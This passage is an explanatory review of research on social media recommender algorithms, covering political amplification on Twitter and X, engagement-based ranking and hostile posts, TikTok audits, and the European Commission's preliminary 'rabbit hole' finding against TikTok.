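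If the same argument is right, leaving a platform should have more effect than changing its feed, because people who leave stop seeing the accounts they follow. The 2020 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook weakly supports this. Participants reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Twitter's own control group

By one measure, Twitter's algorithm favoured the right before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, most of whom worked for Twitter, compared these users with a sample of those who had ranked feeds. The comparison covered about 11.6 million people without ranking and 46.5 million with it, according to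 The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*.

The study examined posts by members of seven national legislatures between April and August 2020. For each party, it measured how many users saw at least one of the party's posts. An amplification of 0% means ranking made no difference to this reach, and 100% means ranking doubled it. Ranking increased the reach of every major party studied. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main party of the right had a statistically significant advantage over the main party of the left in every country except Germany.

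However, Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and in chronological feeds both politicians in a party reach the same 100 people. Ranking then doubles each politician's reach to 200. If one party's politicians still reach the same people as each other, the party's reach also doubles, an amplification of 100%. If the other party's politicians now reach two separate groups of 200, that party's reach quadruples, an amplification of 300%, although ranking helped all four politicians equally. The advantage for right-wing parties may therefore come from how ranking spread their posts across users, rather than from a general preference for right-wing politicians.

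Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties, such as Die Linke and AfD in Germany, less than moderate parties. The results for American news depended on who had rated the outlets. By one set of ratings, ranking amplified partisan sources on both sides more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. By another, it amplified left-wing partisan sources the least of any category.

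These figures probably understate the effect of ranking. People in the control group saw posts that users with ranked feeds had shared, which made the two groups more alike. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm changed over the years partly because of the experiment.

Huszár and colleagues measured what people saw but not their opinions. Twitter's control group was better suited to a test of long-term persuasion than Gauthier and colleagues' participants, because its members had not chosen the chronological feed and had never used the ranked one. A survey of the control and treatment groups in 2020 could have measured the effect of four years of ranking without self-selection.

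The cause of the rightward tilt is also uncertain. Zhuravskaya says her team's experiment cannot distinguish deliberate favouritism by X's owner from an algorithm that promotes whatever holds people's attention. She sees a hint of the second in the follow lists, because users did not start following the liberal activists whom the algorithm also promoted. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, similarly argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for engagement, which could favour a different side in another country. X later released code for its recommender, but the release appears to leave out the weights that determine which posts get priority, according to Leibniz Institute for Media Research's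 *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. Without those weights, outsiders cannot settle the question by reading the code.

No direct replication of the X experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest study is a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026). It fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulated a chronological feed. Under this feed, users spread their retweets over more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of politicians and outlets overlapped more. When all users had the chronological feed, this happened in every month.

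An experiment on individuals could miss such a change in the debate as a whole, and Pisani and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method. But their model reproduces the observed separation between audiences only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61 between simulated and actual values. It also assumes that users never retweet an account they did not retweet the month before. Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence lasts because users take up new accounts, which the simulated users cannot do.

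## What ranking for engagement rewards

In an engagement ranking, a predicted reply raises a post's score whether the user is thanking the author or calling them a liar. If people react most to posts that anger them, the ranker will tend to rank those posts higher, even though nobody designed it to make people angry.

The early evidence for this was a correlation. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts on Facebook and Twitter about the opposing political side got more engagement. But users might have chosen to follow angry accounts, in which case angry posts would do well under any ranking. To measure the ranker's effect, researchers need to compare its feed with one based only on whom users follow, and preferably also ask users what they want to see.

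### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Two of the researchers, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had also worked on the simulation of users whose tastes moved round a circle. The team collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

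The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility to a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
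| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranked feed increased all four emotions the researchers measured, although they had expected it to make people happier and less angry because Twitter wanted users to come back. Readers liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall but liked the political ones less. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but that extra time was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political tweets they were getting.

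Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. So a feed that gave people what they asked for would have been closer to a filter bubble than the one that maximized engagement.

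The small pool of tweets to choose from may partly explain this. Half of them came from the engagement ranking, and polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostility without increasing like-minded content.

The questions about political feelings measured users' reactions to a single tweet, seconds after they read it, and those reactions may not last. When Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on for seven weeks, affective polarization didn't change.

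### Posts at odds with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feed with people's general values rather than their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X rated the importance of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed.

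They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If a user ranks five values from first to fifth, and the algorithm ranks the same five third, fourth, first, fifth and second, the correlation is −0.1.

Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted. People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, and the algorithm favoured the posts that matched them less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

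The study didn't directly measure ragebait or what users hate, and a post that expresses a value someone ranks low might bore them instead of enraging them. News coverage still described the finding as being about anger. Engadget's headline was *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, and Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, wrote that the algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it".

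It is also unclear how much the mismatch depends on the individual user. The paper appears to compare every user with the same estimates of what the algorithm promotes. Those estimates were highest for conservation values, such as conformity to rules, security and tradition, and negative for caring and concern for others. An algorithm that gave everyone more posts about rules and tradition would not match the values of anyone who puts caring first, even if it had learned nothing about what annoys that person. It would also match Republicans' values better than Democrats' if Republicans care more about tradition.

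### How a few replies can steer a feed

Epstein and colleagues offer a more personal explanation, based on the kinds of engagement that X counts. The posts that participants liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to showed almost no such fit, with correlations of −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, which suggests that some people were replying in order to argue.

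Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranker could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. At the maximum weight, if all other engagement were likes, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total score (184 of 277 points per 100 reactions).

In the proposed loop, a user sees a post they object to and replies. The ranker records the reply and raises its estimate of how likely this user is to reply to similar posts, which it can do without detecting that the user is angry. Because replies carry so much weight, a small rise in that estimate can lift such posts above ones the user would probably like. The user then sees more of them, has more chances to argue, and provides more evidence that they reply to such posts.

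This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 reactions from 149 people over 24 hours. If the 6.8% refers to those reactions, it rests on about 65 replies. The researchers also didn't follow anyone's feed over time to see whether replying changed it, and they say future work must test the mechanism causally. Epstein told Gault that he didn't know why the mismatch was greater for Democrats. There might be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats might be more willing to argue with posts they dislike. Stanford University (2026) presents the findings as evidence of a tension between users' values and the posts they react to.

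The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *斯坦福大学研究* (2026) that X had not formally responded by 19 August 2026, two days after publication. But it also reported that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had changed the algorithm and cut recommendations of ragebait by an order of magnitude. The study's data were nearly two years old by then, so both the finding and Bier's statement could be correct. Outsiders would need to collect new feeds to check.

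### Turning hostility up and down

Piccardi and colleagues changed what people saw over a period of time, which neither of the previous studies did. Their experiment included 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. All participants identified as Democrats or Republicans, and politics made up at least 5% of their feeds. A browser extension intercepted each feed as it loaded, and a language model scored the political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight.

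The extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day experiment. It then moved hostile posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's own politics. Each group had its own control group. The experiment's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports the results in degrees on the usual 100-point warmth scale.

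| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The researchers estimate that these effects are about as large as three years of change in American affective polarization. On that scale, the confidence interval for the first result runs from about eleven weeks to nearly six years, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The two opposite changes moved feelings in opposite directions, which is better evidence than either result alone. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

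Adding a few hostile posts had about as much effect as moving down nearly all of them. The extension added an average of 11 a day in one group and moved down 85 a day in the other. People may respond more to an increase than to a decrease, as Nyhan and colleagues suggested might happen with like-minded content on Facebook. But the intervals are so wide that the true effects could differ considerably.

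In surveys within the feed, anger fell by 5.05 points out of 100 when the researchers moved hostile posts down, and rose by 5.13 points when they added more. A survey the day after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, but the change in warmth remained. This was the final measurement, so the researchers can't say whether that change lasted longer.

This experiment found an effect on affective polarization where the Facebook experiments had not, probably because it targeted hostile posts directly. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and most posts from like-minded sources aren't attacks on anyone. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw before the changes, a larger share than all political posts made up in the median American Facebook user's feed in 2020.

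### Does hostility pay?

A company benefits commercially from showing hostile posts only if they increase use of its service or its advertising revenue. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether they do in a study forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*. For six weeks, their browser extension hid posts that software had flagged as toxic on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Average time on Facebook fell by about 10%, and people saw fewer advertisements. They spent some of that time on sites where the extension hid nothing, so a company that hid toxic posts when its competitors did not would lose some of its users' time to them.

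Piccardi and colleagues found weaker evidence that showing people fewer hostile posts reduces engagement. In their preprint, removing or adding hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though the differences were in the expected direction. When hostile posts were moved down, participants liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with less hostile feeds did spend less time on X and liked fewer posts. The researchers also found in the preprint that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If so, a ranker might promote hostile posts mainly because they are political.

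The largest test points in both directions. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, invited researchers to submit alternative ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. Beknazar-Yuzbashev was on this team too. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people:

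- Uprank Bridging moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which, for instance, a liberal figure took a typically conservative position.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
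- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 s.d. The gap between people's warmth for their own party and for the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Two algorithms had statistically significant effects on their own: Add News (0.044 s.d.) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042 s.d.). There was no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

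The evidence for the reduction in polarization is limited. The reduction was significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes. Survey responses also fell from 16,823 at sign-up to 3,739 in the final round, although the participants who left did not differ detectably from those who stayed. On the other hand, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw their ordinary feeds on them, which would tend to make the effects look smaller.

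Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. These changes are small, but the increase on X suggests that its algorithm wasn't already maximizing time on the site, since outside researchers increased it just by rearranging, removing and adding posts. X's ranker may favor replies over time on the site, or it may just be imperfect. Either way, an engagement ranker promoting something doesn't prove that the company profits from it.

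Users didn't necessarily enjoy the improved feeds. An index of positive experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mostly because of two algorithms, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that these algorithms may have displaced posts people valued. An experiment on the social network Bluesky instead limited the influence of a small number of extreme users. According to Northwestern University (2026), participants with this feed saw less toxic content than those with an engagement-based feed and reported enjoying Bluesky more after the election.

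The Prosocial Ranking Challenge surveyed people while the extension was still altering their feeds, so the experiment suggests that an effect can persist for as long as the new ranking does. It didn't test what happens when the old ranking returns. The challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, describes the effects of an algorithmic change as "permanent, and potentially compounding", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

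### Provoking people without changing them

A ranker can exploit people's reactions without changing their preferences. For example, someone might like 8% of agreeable posts and reply to 0.3% of them, but like only 1% of infuriating posts and reply to 1.5% (these rates are invented). If a like is worth 1 point and a reply 27, an agreeable post scores 0.08 + 0.081 = 0.161 and an infuriating one scores 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.415. The ranker will fill this person's feed with infuriating posts. It does this by predicting their reactions, which could stay the same for years.

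Their behaviour would still look different in the service's records. Even with perfect forecasts, the expected log loss would fall from 0.279 to 0.056 for likes, because likes would become rare, and rise from 0.020 to 0.078 for replies. Prediction error can therefore rise or fall a great deal because the ranker shows different posts, even when the person seeing them has not changed.

A ranker of this kind needs no long-horizon training, because the reply comes straight away. It also doesn't have to polarize its users first to satisfy them later, as the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did. The audits by Milli's and Epstein's groups are better explained by a system that gains from how people already behave than by the kind in Russell's argument, which gains by changing what people want.

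Ranking for engagement can show users more opposing views as well as more like-minded ones. In Milli and colleagues' study, Twitter showed people more tweets from the other side than they would have chosen. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that Twitter also favoured like-minded accounts, at least for users on the left. For far-left participants, ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts they followed by 21.8% (95% interval 5.0% to 42.6%), while the estimate for right-leaning accounts was −11.2%, with an interval that included zero. Both findings can be true because much of the hostility people see comes from their own side. The posts that Piccardi and colleagues added to feeds matched their readers' politics and still made those readers colder towards the other party.

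That experiment also shows that provoking people can change them as a side effect. The ranker would gain from the change itself only if people engaged more after becoming more hostile. Stray and colleagues cite related experiments that suggest this could happen, in which less polarized users liked and shared less polarizing content. None of these experiments tested it directly by showing one group more hostile posts for several months, returning everyone to the same feed, and then comparing how much each group engaged.

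## TikTok and the European Union's rabbit-hole case

On X, someone who replies to a post to argue with it may get more posts like it. European regulators accuse TikTok of making a similar mistake with viewing time. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's recommender had a "rabbit hole effect" that put the company in breach of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The case concerns the "For You" feed, which plays one recommended video after another. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission thinks this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

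### The allegation and TikTok's answer

The European Commission argues that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's algorithm treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more of them (press release IP/26/2361, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). But people also watch things because they are worried, upset or unable to look away.

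The Commission accuses TikTok of failing in two duties under the DSA. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks, including how the design of their recommenders affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

TikTok had already acknowledged in its 2025 risk report that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Its main remedy is "dispersion", which is meant to avoid long runs of similar videos. The company rated the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because it deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove.

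Commission officials told journalists that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). The Commission says this is because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the button. As an invented example, suppose a recommender scores videos by expected seconds of viewing and cuts the score by a fifth for any subject the user has marked "not interested". If a user marks diet videos this way, one she would watch for 30 seconds still scores 24, while a travel video she would watch for 20 seconds scores 20, so she keeps getting diet videos.

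The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose only videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They are keeping their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers can't yet check the results.

In a statement quoted in Reuters' *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

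The finding is preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission also wants TikTok to redesign the feed to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time to choose videos.

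### A narrower feed without a new taste

A feed can narrow sharply while the user's preferences stay the same. Suppose someone finishes 60% of the diet videos she sees and 40% of all other videos, and these rates never change. Diet videos make up 10% of her feed at first. After each session, the recommender adjusts each subject's share of the feed to match its share of the videos she finished. Diet videos rise to 14% of the feed after one session and 86% after ten.

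She is also no easier to predict. A forecaster who knows both rates has the same expected log loss, 0.673, for diet videos as for everything else. The recommender in this example detected a mild preference and exaggerated it while optimizing only for the next session.

Whether a feed harms its user is a separate question from whether it is narrow or changes what she likes. A feed full of woodworking videos is narrow but probably harmless. Seeing many diet videos might make someone miserable even if she liked them no more than before. The Commission's case is about repeated exposure and its effect on well-being, so it could succeed without any evidence that TikTok changes what people want. A final decision against TikTok would therefore do little to support Russell's argument that recommenders change people's preferences.

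### What donated histories show

People in the EU have a legal right to obtain the data that companies hold about them. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used viewing histories that 347 TikTok users had obtained under this right and donated to researchers. They analysed the first 1,000 videos in each of the 220 histories that were long enough.

The researchers classed a video as following from earlier behaviour if it met any of seven conditions. For example, a video qualified if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end. A little over half of the videos qualified, but some hashtags are so common that some matches are accidental. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, 20% still qualified. They concluded that TikTok was exploiting users' known interests in 30% to 50% of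 its recommendations. If half of the videos qualify, including every personalized video and 20% of the rest, then about 38% are personalized.

The proportion stayed roughly level after the first 100 videos, which is evidence against a feed that keeps narrowing. However, the measure doesn't count subjects, so someone whose last 50 videos included 25 about dieting could get the same score as someone who saw five on each of five hobbies. The period was also short. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an estimate that the median user watches about 90 videos a day, so 1,000 videos would take about 11 days.

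Personalization varied widely between users. On average, 74% of videos counted as personalized in the 40 most personalized feeds, compared with 31% in the 40 least personalized. Users in the first group liked 14% of the videos they saw, and 30% of their videos came from accounts they followed. In the second group, those figures were 3% and 2%. Vombatkere and colleagues infer that likes and follows drive personalization most, and that viewing time matters less. But their conditions for counting a video as personalized include matches with liked videos and followed accounts, so people who like and follow more will tend to score higher whatever the algorithm does.

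The Commission's proposal to remove viewing time as a signal would achieve little if other signals matter more. Experiments with test accounts have produced conflicting results. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation in 2021 found that viewing time strongly affected recommendations. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) found that following an account had the strongest effect, though watching for longer mattered more than liking. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching some videos for longer narrowed a feed even without likes or follows. Viewing time is also the only signal that every video produces. The people with the least personalized feeds liked about 30 videos in 1,000, so without viewing time the recommender would have little to learn from.

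### How quickly test accounts' feeds narrow

*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* also cites a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues, in which TikTok often amplified content that matched an account's interests within 200 recommendations, a little over two days of viewing for the median user. Such figures may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports little success in reproducing earlier audits, partly because the platform keeps changing.

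Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts for 10 or 16 days each, in September 2025 and January 2026. They gave each account an interest in US politics, vaccination, climate change or the flat-earth theory, and for most accounts a side to take. Cooking served as a neutral comparison. A language model read each video's description and transcript and decided whether it suited the account. The account watched suitable videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest.

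Feeds adapted much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to any of the disputed topics except US politics. For vaccines and climate change, TikTok tended to recommend neutral videos over disputed ones. So TikTok narrows feeds, but this audit gives little evidence that it favours divisive subjects in general. The audit didn't test videos about sadness or body image, which are the subject of the Commission's case. The *Wall Street Journal* did test videos about depression, and its accounts that lingered on them were often shown many more.

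Accounts like these can overstate how much a real user's feed would narrow. In the invented example above, an account that finished every diet video and skipped everything else would see only diet videos after one session, while they would make up just 14% of the woman's feed. Most people also have several interests. If she had five, each starting at 10% of her feed, and a 60% chance of finishing any video about them, none would make up more than about 20% after ten sessions. Unlike a script, she might also get bored with a subject.

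Scripts don't always exaggerate personalisation, however. Vombatkere and colleagues ran five bots that mostly watched, skipped, liked and followed at random, and only 31% of their videos were classed as following from earlier behaviour, well below the figure for real users. The result depends on how consistently the script behaves. Some people behave rather like a single-interest script. A teenager preoccupied with her weight, for example, may watch every diet video to the end and skip most other things. The Commission is particularly concerned about vulnerable users, so an audit that misrepresents the average user may still be a fair guide to what TikTok shows those most at risk.

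### Partisan skew before the 2024 election

A recommender can also favour one political side. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 accounts a week for 27 weeks, with locations set to New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts played up to 400 videos favouring one party over a day, then played whatever the "For You" feed recommended for six days. The others had no such political training. The researchers kept 323 runs and used three language models to label the political videos. They could label only videos with English transcripts, about 23% of the distinct videos recommended.

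*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, published in *Nature* in 2026, found that accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their politics than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. Videos that attacked the opposing party accounted for most of the imbalance.

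Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain the skew. They simulated 48 recommenders that chose videos by measures such as likes, comments and follower counts. None produced a skew as large as TikTok's, and most favoured Democratic videos. The researchers also calculated that a hidden measure of engagement could explain the result only if the parties differed on it 98 times as much as they do on likes. This makes a simple popularity effect unlikely. But the simulations relied on public totals, which are a poor substitute for TikTok's predictions of how a particular user will respond.

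Pecher and colleagues found the opposite tilt a year later, with political feeds drifting towards left-leaning videos. They suggest that events in the country may be the cause. In both audits, TikTok favoured the side that didn't hold the presidency. A recommender that promotes attacks on whoever is in power would produce both results, but two audits with different methods aren't enough to show that TikTok's works this way.

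The amount of political content in the 2024 accounts' feeds jumped after the day of training, then declined as the accounts watched everything the feed played, though it stayed well above the level for untrained accounts. A feed may therefore stay narrow only if its user keeps watching selectively. The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing positive political videos they agreed with, according to PsyPost. That fits the audit, but it relies on people's memories of their feeds.

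### Did the feed find the interest or create it?

This is hard to answer from viewing histories, as it was from Amazon's review records, because a new interest can start outside the service. It would help to know whether someone had searched for or lingered on videos about a subject before TikTok began recommending them. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) notes that existing research had not linked changes in users over time to the recommendations they received.

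An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would measure people's interests, then randomly choose some to see many more videos on a subject none of them had shown interest in. After a few months, everyone would get the same mixed feed. If the chosen group still watched, searched for and chose videos on that subject more often, the earlier feed must have caused the difference. The test should also include unfamiliar creators, in case people had only discovered creators they would always have liked.

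Researchers couldn't ethically do this with videos about self-harm, but they could use a harmless subject such as pottery, or reduce people's exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok may already have relevant data. Martin describes a Bloomberg report that when the company made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't establish how such a feed affects people in general. But if TikTok assigned users to the group at random, researchers could compare their later searches and well-being with those of other users to learn whether repeated exposure changed what they looked for or harmed them.

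## Why simulations and field studies give different answers

In simulations, recommenders have made users' choices converge, driven away whole types of reader and moved people's tastes round a circle. On real services, changing the recommender has often changed what people saw and clicked on, but has rarely had more than a small effect on what they thought. The table compares some of the studies on four points that could explain the difference.

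| Study | Outcome | Length | What the recommender controls | Whose behaviour it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 homogenization simulation | Overlap in choices | 100 steps | The order of nearly every item | All users, who all use it |
| Jiang and colleagues' simulation | Strength of interests | 5,000 steps | Every item the user sees | The same user |
| Canadian retailer | Spread of sales | 2 weeks | A panel on product pages | Mostly shoppers who saw no recommendations |
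| YouTube opinion experiments | Opinions on an issue | 23 minutes on average | Four suggestions after each video | Nobody (no retraining) |
| Facebook, fewer like-minded posts | Political attitudes | 3 months | One feed among many sources | Mostly users outside the experiment |
| X, algorithm on or off | Political attitudes | 7 weeks | One feed among many sources | Mostly users outside the experiment |

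Some of the disagreement comes from comparing studies that measured different outcomes. The 2018 simulation found effects on choices, and so did field experiments that measured them. For instance, the retailer's panels concentrated sales, and background news videos changed what people watched on YouTube. Simulations and field studies disagree more about effects on tastes and opinions.

The time spans of simulations and field studies are hard to compare because a simulated step has no fixed length. The 2018 simulation retrained its recommender 90 times. That would take nine months at the retailer's rate of once every three days, but ByteDance's system could retrain that many times within a day. A simulation like this can show that users eventually converge, but not how long that takes.

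Simulated users also tend to get everything from the recommender. In the Facebook experiment, the share of like-minded content fell by 17.5 percentage points. If Facebook supplied only a tenth of someone's political information (an invented figure), that drop would have changed their overall mix by less than two points. Researchers can control much more of what participants see in an artificial setting. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people, in which simple changes to how posts were sampled and ranked affected participants' beliefs.

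### A recommender that learned from its own intervention

Field experiments can capture some retraining. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night use of a large Chinese short-video platform. For a week in 2022, the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users, and stopped for each user once they had been shown one.

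The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it had little data to correct the mistake. Their reactions to the sleep reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity entertainment.

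The effect is surprisingly large for one video of under thirty seconds. About 18% of the treatment group got a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole effect came from the extra 16%, their total use must have risen by about 13%, unless they were much heavier users than average. A feedback loop could amplify a small signal this much, but the result needs repeating elsewhere. It also doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed, since the researchers' own explanation is that the recommender detected an interest people already had.

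### The amplification paradox

Several audits found that following YouTube's recommendations led automated viewers to more extreme or problematic videos. But records of real viewers suggest that few people reach extreme videos this way. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation to show how both findings could be true.

They arranged 600 users from left to right politically and gave them 600 items in five categories, from far left to far right. Centrist items appealed to many users, and extreme items to only a few at either end. For each user, the recommender found the ten others with the most similar histories and suggested 20 items based on what they had consumed. The researchers first let users choose according to their tastes, to give the recommender some data. They then added new users under two rules.

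Under the first rule, users picked recommendations at random, as an audit's automated viewers might. Their recommendations included more and more items from both extremes, wherever they started. For those who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. This is probably because a random click on an unusual item makes a user resemble the few people who consume many such items.

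Under the second rule, users were more likely to pick items they valued. Those who started in the centre rarely got extreme recommendations and rarely chose them. To decide whether the recommender amplified a category, the researchers compared users' choices with what those users would have picked from the whole catalogue. Suppose someone values each of the 75 far-right items at 3 and each of the other 525 at 1. Without a recommender, 225/750, or 30%, of that person's choices would be far-right. If the figure with a recommender is 25%, the recommender has reduced far-right consumption. In the simulation, the recommender reduced consumption of extreme items on average.

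Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn little about radicalization from audits that don't model what users want. They add that the effect depends on how few people like an item, not on its politics, so it could also occur with videos about Japanese carpentry.

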